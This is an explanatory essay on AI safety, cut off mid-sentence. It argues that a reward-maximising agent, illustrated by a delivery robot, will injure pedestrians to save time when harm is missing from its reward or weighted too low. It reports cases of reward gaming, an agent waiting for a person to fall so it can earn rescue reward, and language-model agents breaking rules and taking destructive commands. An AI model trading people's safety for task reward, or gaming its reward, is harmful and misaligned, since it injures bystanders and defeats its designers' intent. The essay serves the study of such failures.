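# Why a reward-maximising agent may injure people to save time, and why it has no built-in sense that this is wrong

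## The delivery robot and how a learning agent chooses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each step, the program receives a number, called the *reward*, and it gradually shifts towards the behaviour that produces the largest total. The program and any machinery it controls are together called the *agent*. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers, experimental driving software and large language models.

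An agent that ranks its options only by expected reward will injure someone to save time whenever the time saved adds more to that reward than the injury takes away. For example, a delivery robot might run over a pedestrian in its way because that gets the parcel to the door a few seconds sooner. The robot's motors and software are not faulty, and it is choosing the action with the highest expected reward. "Harm" here means a physical injury to a person caused by the robot's movements.

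### States, actions and reward

Designers usually describe an agent's training task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the agent's action. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives the example of a robot that carries a package across a narrow bridge. The *state* is the information the agent acts on. On an empty bridge, the robot's position is enough. The robot's *actions* are moving left, right, up and down. A table gives the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each such step. The robot gets +1 for reaching its destination and 0 for everything else.

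A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. One run through the task produces a string of rewards, and their sum is the *return*:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where T is the number of steps. The same policy can bring different returns on different days, since doors stick and people move about. What counts is therefore the *expected return*, the average over all the ways the run could go, each weighted by its probability:

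$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi]$$

The number J ranks all policies, with policy A above policy B if J is higher for A. A different J will usually produce a different ranking, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. A *reward maximiser* is an agent that always picks the top-ranked policy. Here, "picks" and "chooses" mean only that the program computes or has learned which option scores highest, and carries it out.

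The section *12.2 One-Off Decisions* in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook describes a delivery robot that can take a short way, with a 20% chance of falling down the stairs, or a long way, with a 1% chance. It can also wear pads, which soften the fall but add weight. The textbook scores each outcome from 0 to 100. With pads on the short way, a fall scores 35 and a safe arrival 95, so the expected score is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The short way without pads comes to 80.6, the long way without pads to 79.2, and the long way with pads to 74.55. So the robot puts on the pads and takes the short way, although it will fall one time in five. The fall counts only as a low score weighted by its probability, and the robot would take the long way if falls scored low enough. The same section says of aircraft maintenance that one might hope the aim is to minimise accidents,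 but often the aim is profit and "accidents are simply costs taken into account".

### The example in numbers

A pedestrian is in the robot's path. The robot earns +100 for completing a delivery and loses 1 for each second it takes. Going around the pedestrian takes 60 seconds, and driving straight into them takes 52, assuming for now that the impact neither slows nor damages the robot. The reward function has no term for the collision.

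| Way | Time | For the delivery | For the time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the pedestrian | 60 s | +100 | −60 | 40 |
| Through the pedestrian | 52 s | +100 | −52 | 48 |

The way through scores 8 points more because it is eight seconds faster. The 100 points for delivery appear in both rows, so they don't affect the choice between routes. They are needed only because, without them, an agent that loses a point per second would score highest by ending the task at once, if it could.

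Nothing here depends on the word "reward". Let the cost of a run be its return with the sign changed, C = −G. The policy with the highest expected return is then the policy with the lowest expected cost:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi] = \arg\min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[C \mid \pi]$$

In the example, the costs are −40 and −48, of which −48 is lower. Adding 100 to both keeps their order and gives 60 and 52, which are the travel times. A robot that minimises travel time therefore makes the same choice as one that maximises reward. Knox and colleagues note that this quantity is called utility in utility theory, cost in planning and control, and return in reinforcement learning. In the *Terminology* section of his textbook on planning, Steven LaValle traces the name "reinforcement learning" to the habit of describing problems in terms of reward. He suggests that if researchers had used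 cost instead, they might have called the subject "cost-based learning". The word "reward" suggests that the agent feels pleasure, or at least wants something, but the mathematics includes neither pleasure nor wanting.

Nor does the reward need an explicit charge for time. Many designers multiply later rewards by a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Dargasz's robot pays nothing for time, but the thesis suggests γ = 0.99. At one step per second, a reward of +1 on the 52nd step is then worth 0.99⁵¹, or about 0.60, and on the 60th step 0.99⁵⁹, or about 0.55. The faster way wins again. (The delivery example leaves discounting out, which amounts to setting γ to 1.)

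A pedestrian can be missing from either the state or the reward in such a problem. In Dargasz's first version of the bridge, the state holds only the robot's position, so the robot could not tell an occupied bridge from an empty one. A second version adds each person's position to the state, along with how long they could stay afloat after falling in the river. The delivery robot's state also includes the pedestrian, since otherwise it could not steer round them. The pedestrian is missing only from the reward, so a better camera would not change the result.

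A learning agent does not start out with the figures 40 and 48. It has to estimate them, and one standard method, Q-learning, shows how little goes into the estimate. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its current guess at the return that will follow. After each step it corrects the guess:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

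Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the guess. The update has no term for the pedestrian's injury. Suppose that going through the pedestrian and going round are each a single action that ends the task and gives its whole return at once. The bracket then shrinks to the return minus the old guess. With α at 0.1 and both guesses starting at 0, one trip through the pedestrian raises the guess for that action to 4.8, and one trip round raises the other guess to 4. After ten trips each way, the guesses are about 31 and 26, and they keep rising towards 48 and 40. During training the agent mostly takes the action with the higher guess and occasionally a random one, so it soon goes through the pedestrian on most runs.

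### Relatives of the example

The robot is an illustration with round numbers, but similar examples appear in the literature. The closest is in section 13.10, *Social Impact*, of Poole and Mackworth's textbook. They write that a delivery robot should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though outdoors it may be unable to avoid ants. If the robot is told to be as quick as possible, the best course of action according to its specified rewards may include some of these side effects.

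*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) describes an experiment with almost the same reward as the delivery example. In "Grab a Milk", a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk from the far corner. It receives 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step. Sixteen babies are in the room. The robot comforts the five who are crying if it moves onto their squares, and hurts any of the other eleven it crosses. None of this affects the reward, which Wu and Lin call defective for that reason. There are 48,620 shortest routes, each taking 18 steps and returning a total of 3. A reward maximiser therefore has no reason either to spare the quiet babies or to hurt them. The pedestrian case is worse because injuring the pedestrian saves time, which increases the reward.

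Real delivery robots sometimes hurt people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 813* describes a semi-autonomous robot, operated by Starship Technologies, that reportedly reversed abruptly into an Arizona State University employee in September 2023. That robot may not have traded her injury for time, and the example in this section is not meant to describe it.

### The argument in six premises

The argument has six steps. The fourth and sixth are conclusions drawn from the earlier steps, but critics can dispute any of the six, so it helps to number them all as premises.

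1. The agent ranks policies only by expected return.
2. Harm affects the ranking only through reward.
3. Sometimes the harmful way saves more reward than the harm costs.
4. So the agent takes the harmful way.
5. An agent that avoids harm only when harm costs reward has no aversion to harm as such.
6. So designers must supply the protection.

The main objection to premise 1 is that real machines may not work the way it describes, since reward may shape a system that does not itself rank anything by reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a strong form of the whole argument in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities). Yet Byrnes concedes that these methods do not produce perfect maximisers, and he largely exempts today's language models because they mostly imitate text written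 by people. A commenter on another of his posts, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), objects that reinforcement learning is a growing part of how developers train those models. A smaller objection concerns the word "expected". An agent that maximises expected return treats a certain 40 and a coin toss between 0 and 80 as equally good. Many sensible people would prefer the certain 40, and a designer could build an agent that does too.

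Premise 2 depends on the agent's architecture, because harm can also affect a decision through a *constraint*, a limit on behaviour that is separate from the reward. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes a planner that can weigh broken rules against time. In emergency mode, the planner picks a plan that takes 30 units of time and collects 15 penalty points, whereas in ordinary mode it picks one that takes 67 units and collects none. To protect human life, the framework adds a constraint that makes the agent comply whenever breaking a rule could hurt someone. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), on self-driving cars, includes harm in the reward instead. One optional term subtracts 100 when the car swerves and hits a pedestrian, and another comes from a model trained on people's judgements. Premise 2 fits this design, but it fails for the planner once the constraint is in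 place.

Premise 3 depends on the sizes of the rewards and penalties. A robot that hits a person will usually stop and may break, and the police may contact its owner. A designer can also add a *harm penalty*, a negative reward for injuring someone, and make it larger than any reward for saving time. Byrnes discusses a larger-scale version of this objection, that laws and markets will create incentives for good behaviour. The word "sometimes" means that one case is enough to make the premise true. How much the premise matters in practice depends on how many cases there are, which depends on the particular rewards and streets.

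If the first three premises hold, the fourth follows for an agent that finds its best policy. The remaining doubt is whether the agent is competent enough to find it. It may never have tried the faster way in training, or may be unable to represent it. Another commenter on Byrnes's post writes that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would not sacrifice a pawn to save humanity, but would not bribe a judge either, because "It's just not thinking about anything off the chessboard."

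The dispute over premise 5 is philosophical, because it depends on what an aversion to harm "as such" would be. Byrnes calls an agent a ruthless sociopath if it is indifferent to other people's welfare except where that welfare affects its own goals. But if the reward itself contains a term for injury, a critic can ask why avoiding injury is any less the agent's own goal than arriving on time. On Byrnes's account, the human brain also chooses its actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not callous, which Byrnes attributes to an unusual reward function. If that is right, learning motives from reward does not by itself rule out real concern for others.

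Premise 6 contains a "must", which does not follow from facts about how an agent ranks its policies. The argument also needs the premise that nobody should injure a pedestrian to save eight seconds. Few people would reject that premise, but it is a moral one and the first five do not include it. Critics can also accept the duty and dispute whose it is. They might assign it to legislators or to the people who lay out pavements, and an optimist may expect a clever enough agent to work out what its designers meant and act on that. Even if the duty falls on the designers, there is still the question of what form the protection should take. Dargasz argues that scoring outcomes with rewards ties the designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong, while a filter of fixed rules ties the designer to deontology, which judges acts by whether they conform to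 rules. Philosophers have not settled which is correct, and in the thesis Dargasz looks for a design that depends on neither.

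## Harm that the reward does not mention

The reward in the delivery example has no term for the pedestrian, so harming the pedestrian does not itself lower the reward. Premise 3 requires the harmful way to save more reward than the agent loses through the harm. This is the easiest case for that premise, because any saving is enough.

### A missing term is a weight of zero

Suppose a designer scores each run with a weighted sum:

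$$G = 100\,D - t + w\,H$$

D is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise, t is the time in seconds, H is 1 if the robot injures someone and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight on injury. Deleting the injury term gives every run the same score as setting w to 0. The expected return still ranks every policy, including those that injure people, so the deletion doesn't leave the agent to decide how much injury matters. A human courier told only to "be quick" assumes that they should also keep pedestrians safe, but the robot has only the reward to guide it.

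In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split a reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the environment. The environment part is harder to write because it has to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task. They note that nobody can assign a reward to every consequence, so the consequences left out get zero. They connect this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI, which is that a description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

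A robot with a weight of zero is indifferent to harm, whereas a malicious robot would have a positive w. With w = 5, it would drive into the pedestrian even if that took up to five seconds longer than going round. With w = 0, it would never take longer in order to hurt someone, but if hitting the pedestrian and going round take equally long, they score the same.

An indifferent robot also differs from one that makes an error. A robot with w = −1,000 and a faulty camera may hit a pedestrian it failed to detect, which a better camera would prevent. Lindner and colleagues exclude such cases by counting only side effects that would still occur if an oracle gave the agent the best policy for its reward. More training doesn't protect people from an indifferent robot, because the mistake is the designer's and training makes the robot more reliable at finding the route that harms them.

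### From a vase to a pedestrian

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which an office-cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. In the paper's second version, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The paper explains that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" about the rest, and that the agent may then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". As the arithmetic above shows, saving one second is enough when the harm has a weight of zero in the reward.

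A designer who thinks of the vase can attach a negative reward to breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues argue that the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out electrical sockets or damaging walls, and that listing them all may not be feasible. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to make things worse.

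*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a later paper that presents a set of small test environments, adds people to the vase example by listing "bumping into humans" along with scratching the furniture. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses an agent that must get from A to B as quickly as possible with a vase on the shortest path. This is the delivery example with a vase in place of the pedestrian.

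The two cases have the same mathematics, but the argument from long lists fits the vase better. A designer can easily forget a wall socket, but hardly anyone who builds a robot for pavements will forget pedestrians. With people, the designer is more likely to overlook an unusual situation, such as someone lying on the ground, or a particular kind of injury.

### How trial and error finds the way through

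The earlier Q-learning calculation treated each route as a single action, but splitting the trip at the pedestrian shows more of what the agent learns. From the near side, driving straight ahead takes 2 seconds and going round takes 10. From the far side, the robot needs another 50 seconds to reach the door, so it earns 100 − 50 = 50 points from there. The totals are 48 for driving straight ahead and 40 for going round, as before.

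The agent's table needs three rows: one for the near side, one for the far side with the pedestrian injured, and one for the far side with the pedestrian unhurt. All guesses start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. The agent takes the action with the higher guess. On the first trip the guesses are equal, and it happens to drive ahead.

| Trip | Way taken | Near side: ahead | Near side: round | Far side, pedestrian injured | Far side, pedestrian unhurt |
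|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ahead | −1 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | Round | −1 | −5 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | Ahead | 11 | −5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 4 | Ahead | 23.25 | −5 | 43.75 | 25 |
| 5 | Ahead | 32.5 | −5 | 46.875 | 25 |

On the third trip, the agent starts with a guess of −1 for driving ahead. It loses 2 points and arrives in a situation that it now rates at 25. The new guess is −1 + 0.5 × (−2 + 25 + 1) = 11. The agent already rated driving ahead higher after two trips, at −1 against −5 for going round, only because going round had taken more seconds. If the agent had gone round first, the table after two trips would have been the same.

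With more training and an occasional random action, both far-side guesses approach 50. So the agent can tell an injured pedestrian from an unhurt one, and it has learned that the difference does not affect its return. The pedestrian appears in the table only as a difference between rows, with nothing to mark them as a person. Every figure would stay the same if a cardboard box that falls over took their place. Four of these five simulated trips would have injured someone on a real pavement.

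### The blocked bridge

Dargasz ran an experiment of this kind with a neural network in place of the table. The map is a seven-by-seven grid with a river and two bridges. A person stands on the left bridge and never moves. If the agent drives onto that square, the person always falls into the water. The agent's input includes the person's position, but it is still rewarded only for arriving, now with a discount factor of 0.9.

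Going by the coordinates in the thesis, the route from the top-left corner takes 6 moves over the left bridge and 14 over the right. The delivery is worth 0.9⁵ (about 0.59) by the left bridge and 0.9¹³ (about 0.25) by the right. The agent learned to cross the left bridge, despite the person standing on it, because that was the shortest route.

Dargasz then switched on a safety filter, a separate network that predicts which moves would push someone off and blocks those moves. In 1,000 test runs from the top-left corner, the agent pushed nobody but made no deliveries, because it kept trying to enter the occupied bridge. The filter did not change the agent's learned scores, which were still higher for the left bridge, and since training was over, the agent could not learn from its failures. Dargasz next trained an agent with the filter on from the start. It made all 1,000 deliveries over the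 right bridge and pushed nobody.

The thousand runs are weaker evidence than they sound, because the grid has no randomness, the person stands still and every test run starts from the same corner. Each series is in effect one run repeated. Dargasz also gives no count of pushes for the agent without the filter. The evidence that this agent would push the person off is the route it learned and the setting that makes every collision a push. The retrained agent learned that the left bridge was closed to it, and it would have learned the same route if the bridge had a locked gate.

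Language models show a similar pattern. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that had no effect on whether the task succeeded, such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents rewarded only for success solved the tasks and broke the rules in nearly every episode. In a second test, a small model typed real commands into a computer. It averaged 3.71 destructive actions per episode, compared with 0.66 when the training also penalised them. This test is a less clear example of indifference because the model completed only about 12% of its tasks, so many of the destructive commands may have been blunders that saved it no effort.

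### Harm as a by-product and harm as a means

The pedestrian's injury is a by-product of the robot's route. The robot uses only the space where the pedestrian is standing, so it would still get its 48 points if they were somewhere else. Harm is a means when the injury itself brings about something that the reward counts, so that the agent would lose that gain if there were no victim.

Amodei and colleagues write that if a human is part of the process that produces the reward, the agent may have an incentive to "coerce or harm them in order to get reward". They also describe a cleaning robot that makes messes so that it can earn more reward by clearing them up. Dargasz's thesis contains a reward with the same weakness, which the agent receives when the last person in the water is safe. If that were the whole reward, an agent could earn it by pushing someone off the bridge and pulling them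 out again. One agent in the thesis, whose reward combined delivery, rescue and a penalty for pushing, learned where a passer-by always fell in, and went there to wait for the fall.

Harm as a means doesn't require malice either, since it can increase reward even when w = 0. A robot that harms people only as a by-product endangers those in its way, so a wider pavement would protect them. More space would not help if injuries produced reward, because the robot would go looking for people.

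### When the collision costs the robot something

A critic of premise 3 can point to the delay and damage that a real collision causes. Whether they are enough to protect the pedestrian depends on the numbers. Suppose the impact delays the robot by d seconds and, with probability p, breaks it on the spot. A broken robot has spent 2 seconds and earns nothing more, so the expected return from driving through is

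$$(1-p)(48-d) + p\,(-2)$$

Some invented but plausible figures give different answers:

| Situation | Delay | Chance of breakdown | Extra time to go round | Return, through | Return, round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light robot, adult | 20 s | 30% | 8 s | 19.0 | 40 | Round |
| Heavy robot, small child | 3 s | 2% | 8 s | 44.1 | 40 | Through |
| Heavy robot, small child, short way round | 3 s | 2% | 2 s | 44.1 | 46 | Round |
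| Light robot, adult, long way round | 20 s | 30% | 40 s | 19.0 | 8 | Through |

A robot loses less speed when it hits a lighter person. If the two move on together after the impact, the robot keeps a share M/(M + m) of its speed, where M is its mass and m the person's. A 30-kilogram robot that hits an 80-kilogram adult keeps 27% of its speed, whereas a 300-kilogram robot that hits a 20-kilogram child keeps 94%. The loss of speed therefore gives the robot a strong reason to avoid a concrete bollard but little reason to avoid a small child.

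Repair costs affect the robot's choice even less than the critic supposes. If the robot reaches the door with a cracked casing, the repair comes after the run has ended, and its cost affects the choice only if the designer has included it in the reward. For the heavy robot and the child, with an eight-second detour, the penalty for damage would have to average more than about 4 points per collision to change the route. The critic is right that running people over will often not increase the reward. But this depends on the robot's weight and the length of the detour, and a collision can still bring a higher reward in the cases where the injury would be worst.

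### Penalising side effects in general

If designers can't list everything the agent shouldn't break, such as a vase, they might penalise side effects in general. A crude way to do this is to penalise any difference between the environment's present state and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that such an agent would also resist changes that people make.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a subtler penalty, *attainable utility preservation*. It charges the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals:

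$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R is the ordinary reward and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Each Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still collect under some other reward function, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. These other reward functions, which can be random, stand in for whatever the designer should have asked for, on the theory that breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve.

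In the delivery example, suppose there are three such functions, and the robot could get 10 on each if it did nothing. Driving through the pedestrian leaves 10, 4 and 6, because the robot can no longer bring about states in which the pedestrian is up and walking. Going round leaves 9, 10 and 10. Driving through therefore loses 10/30 of the total, and going round loses 1/30. If the penalty applies once, then at λ = 30 driving through scores 48 − 10 = 38 and going round scores 40 − 1 = 39, so the robot goes round. At λ = 20 the scores are about 41.3 and 39.3, so it drives through. The two options score the same when λ is about 26.7.

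Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a person paces across the agent's path, and contact removes them from the grid. An ordinary Q-learning agent headed straight for its goal and bumped into the person. With the penalty and 30 random reward functions, the agent reached the goal without touching the person, although no term in its reward was specifically about them.

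*Relative reachability*, developed by Krakovna and colleagues, is a similar measure. It calculates how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be under a chosen baseline, then averages the results over all states. The choice of baseline strongly affects what the agent does. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in their tests took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive for both behaviours.

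Doing nothing is not always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its controller stops acting. They also object that the size of an effect is a poor guide to how bad it is. A chemical plant penalised for the mass of its waste may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless waste. The same objection applies to injuries, because attainable utility preservation measures the agent's options, not anyone's pain. If the state records only a pedestrian's position, the penalty for knocking them down may be close to zero when they get up and walk on with a broken wrist.

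Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues answer that the useful range may be narrow, so that one step down can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. The penalty is also meant to give way when the task is important enough. Krakovna and colleagues want their agent to break eggs to make an omelette but not break a vase to take a shortcut. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes a similar point about breaking a vase to save a life, and concludes that the agent has to understand the value of everything around it relative to its task, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

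Recent work changes parts of the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a penalty that counts only changes for the worse. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the extra reward functions with scores from separate overseers and raise λ automatically after bad outcomes. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target, but if those outcomes are injuries to pedestrians, the adjustment comes after people have been hurt.

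*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a test with language-model agents that grant favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage cut the harmful share of the favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. Feedback that traced broken tests to the exact code responsible cut it to 20.7%, and the agents granted more favours than before. Since information about the effects was enough to reduce the damage, some of it was probably caused by mistake.

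Designers can also limit the agent rather than its side effects. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses keeping a trained policy close to an earlier one and stopping training early, both of which also limit how useful the agent can become. In the delivery example, training would have to stop very early, because two trips were enough for the agent to favour the way through. According to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), developers typically redesign the model when side effects are safety-critical. For a harm as foreseeable as hitting a pedestrian, the simplest redesign is to give injury its own negative weight.

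## What a penalty for harm does and does not achieve

Suppose the designer subtracts L points from the robot's return whenever it injures someone. Driving straight into the pedestrian then returns 48 − L, and going round still returns 40. The robot goes round if L is above 8, so even a penalty of 9 points stops it from running people over to save eight seconds.

Most dangerous driving only risks hurting someone. Suppose the robot can also squeeze past the pedestrian at full speed. The trip again takes 52 seconds, and the pedestrian gets hurt with probability p.

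### The break-even probability

The expected return from squeezing past is 48 − pL. It equals the 40 points for going round when

$$48 - pL = 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p^* = \frac{8}{L}$$

This p* is the *break-even probability*. If the chance of injury is any lower, the robot squeezes past.

| Penalty L | Break-even probability | As odds | Time saved per injury at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
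| 100 | 8% | 1 in 12.5 | 100 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 1 in 125 | about 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 1 in 125,000 | about 11.6 days |

The last column follows from the formula. At the break-even risk, the robot injures one person every L/8 passes on average and saves eight seconds on each pass, so it saves L seconds per injury. Since the reward deducts one point per second, L is the number of seconds that the reward treats as equal to one injury. A fleet that makes a million passes at the break-even risk injures about 8,000 people if L is 1,000 and about 8 if L is 1,000,000. A larger penalty lowers the highest risk the robot will take, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

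The size of the penalty matters only relative to the points deducted per second. If the designer deducted 1,000 points per second, a penalty of 1,000,000 would give the break-even probability in the second row, not the third. Going round may also be dangerous, for instance if it takes the robot into a cycle lane. If going round injures someone with probability q, the robot squeezes past whenever p − q is below 8/L. The robot acts on its own estimates of these probabilities, so if it underestimates p by a factor of ten, it accepts ten times the risk the designer intended.

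A very large penalty can make the robot avoid deliveries altogether. Suppose the robot can decline a delivery and score 0. If even the careful way injures someone with probability q, a delivery scores an average of 40 − qL, which is negative once q exceeds 40/L. With L at 1,000,000, the robot declines any delivery with a risk above 1 in 25,000. The designer may want this from a fully trained robot. But a beginner drives badly, so nearly all its trips exceed that risk, and it may learn to stay parked before it learns to drive.

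### What researchers charge for a crash

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of the penalties that designers choose. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, mostly by corresponding with the people who wrote them. For nine of the ten, they had enough information to compare the score for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the score for a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone affected would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. This can happen if the first half of the drive earns more than the crash penalty takes away, or if a stationary car loses points for wasting time.

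A second test asks how often a car may crash before the reward function ranks driving below parking. Let s be the chance that a drive succeeds. The reward function is indifferent between driving and parking when

$$G(\text{parked}) = s\,G(\text{success}) + (1-s)\,G(\text{crash})$$

There are then s/(1 − s) successful drives for every crash, and the drive that crashes covers half the route. So the distance driven per collision is

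$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length}$$

For example, if success scores 10, a crash −990 and parking 0, driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of success, s, is 0.99. On a ten-kilometre route, that means one collision every 995 kilometres on average.

Knox and colleagues compared the results with crash rates for American drivers. Their lowest standard was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they estimated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this drunk teenager would still have been acceptable under even the strictest of the nine reward functions.

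One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads. Their test also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used, and the human figures cover only collisions that the police recorded. These details could not close a 2,000-fold gap. However, the test shows only which behaviour a perfect maximiser of each reward function would have preferred, not how any car actually drove.

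One practical argument for low penalties is that an agent punished heavily for its early crashes may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. On this view, a low penalty can help early in training, but it is a mistake to leave it in the definition of good driving.

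Low penalties still appear in recent work. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and takes away 50 for a collision. If only those two terms count and a parked car scores 0, driving scores higher than parking unless the car crashes on more than two trips in three. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), arriving earns 25 points, hitting another vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as leaving the road. On those terms alone, a car could hit a pedestrian on up to five trips in eight before parking scored higher. Both papers are about extra methods for controlling risk, so these figures are weak evidence of how their cars behave, but they do suggest that nobody chose the penalties by asking how many collisions an arrival is worth.

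*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) avoids part of the problem. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a stretch that includes a collision scores −5 however much progress the car made. The car also gets no credit for anything that would have come after the collision. But a fatal collision scores the same −5 as a scrape, or as straying more than half a metre off the drivable area.

Some designers want careless drivers in their simulators. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, vary the traffic by drawing each driver's collision weight C at random between 0 and 1. The reward for reaching a waypoint is 0.25, and the penalty for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second is C(1 + 0.1v). At 10 metres per second the penalty is 2C, which is less than the waypoint reward for one driver in eight.

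*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also draws the weight at random, between 0 and 3. A driver with the average weight loses 2 points in a crash at 5 metres per second, but only 0.000025 points for each second of driving. Leaving discounting aside, the driver loses as many points in the crash as in 80,000 seconds of driving, or about 22 hours, and the break-even probability for saving eight seconds is 1 in 10,000. That is a stricter standard than a penalty of 1,000 sets for the delivery robot.

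A lenient reward function doesn't always produce many crashes. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated road users on traffic scenes lasting nine seconds. A vehicle gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision. It can drive on after a crash, so arriving after one collision scores 0.25, which is more than the 0 for not moving. Yet in 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of the vehicles reached their goals and only 0.44% collided, probably because a vehicle could nearly always arrive without a collision and get the full point. The reward function doesn't penalise time taken within the nine seconds, so a collision raised the score only if the vehicle couldn't arrive without one. The delivery robot differs because it gets more reward for being quicker.

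Even a 0.44% collision rate is high for nine seconds of driving. At an assumed average of 36 kilometres an hour, it amounts to one collision about every 20 kilometres. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one crash per 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco.

Designers mostly set these weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward function until the agent drove acceptably. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) says only that its collision penalty was "heuristically chosen". A more systematic method is to ask people which outcomes they prefer and keep only the weights that fit their answers, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes. If someone would rather wait eight seconds than expose a pedestrian to a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, that preference rules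 out every L below 800,000.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a finished reward function's ranking matches a person's preferences. According to the paper, the result may mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones. This is a serious concern for harm penalties, because few people have firm views about the difference between a risk of one in a hundred thousand and one in a million.

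### Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

Even with the right L, the agent still has to learn how likely an injury is. Suppose L is 1,000,000 and the true chance of injury when squeezing past is 1 in 100,000. The expected penalty is then 10 points, more than the 8 the robot saves, so a reward maximiser should go round. But every pass that hurts nobody returns 48. After 10,000 passes there is still a 90% chance that nobody has been hurt, and in that case the robot has learned that squeezing past is better.

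After an injury, the Q-learning rule overcorrects. With a learning rate of 0.1, the guess for squeezing past drops from 48 to −99,952. The robot now goes round and tries the gap only as an occasional random action. Each harmless pass moves the guess a tenth of the remaining way back towards 48. After 90 of them it is above 40 again, and the robot goes back to squeezing past people.

A designer could use a method that averages all past trips equally, but the penalty is so large that the average return would be hard to estimate. The return from squeezing past has a standard deviation of about 3,200 points, and the robot has to detect a difference of 2. To estimate the average to within about one point, it would need ten million passes, and it would injure around 100 people in the process.

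Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, make this argument in general form. Let an accident score −r and every other trip somewhere between −1 and 1. If accidents happen with probability p, they change the expected return by −pr. When r is much smaller than 1/p, that term is negligible, and the agent may do better by overtaking recklessly and completing more manoeuvres. To hold accidents to one in a billion trips, r therefore has to be far more than a billion. But the variance of the return is then roughly

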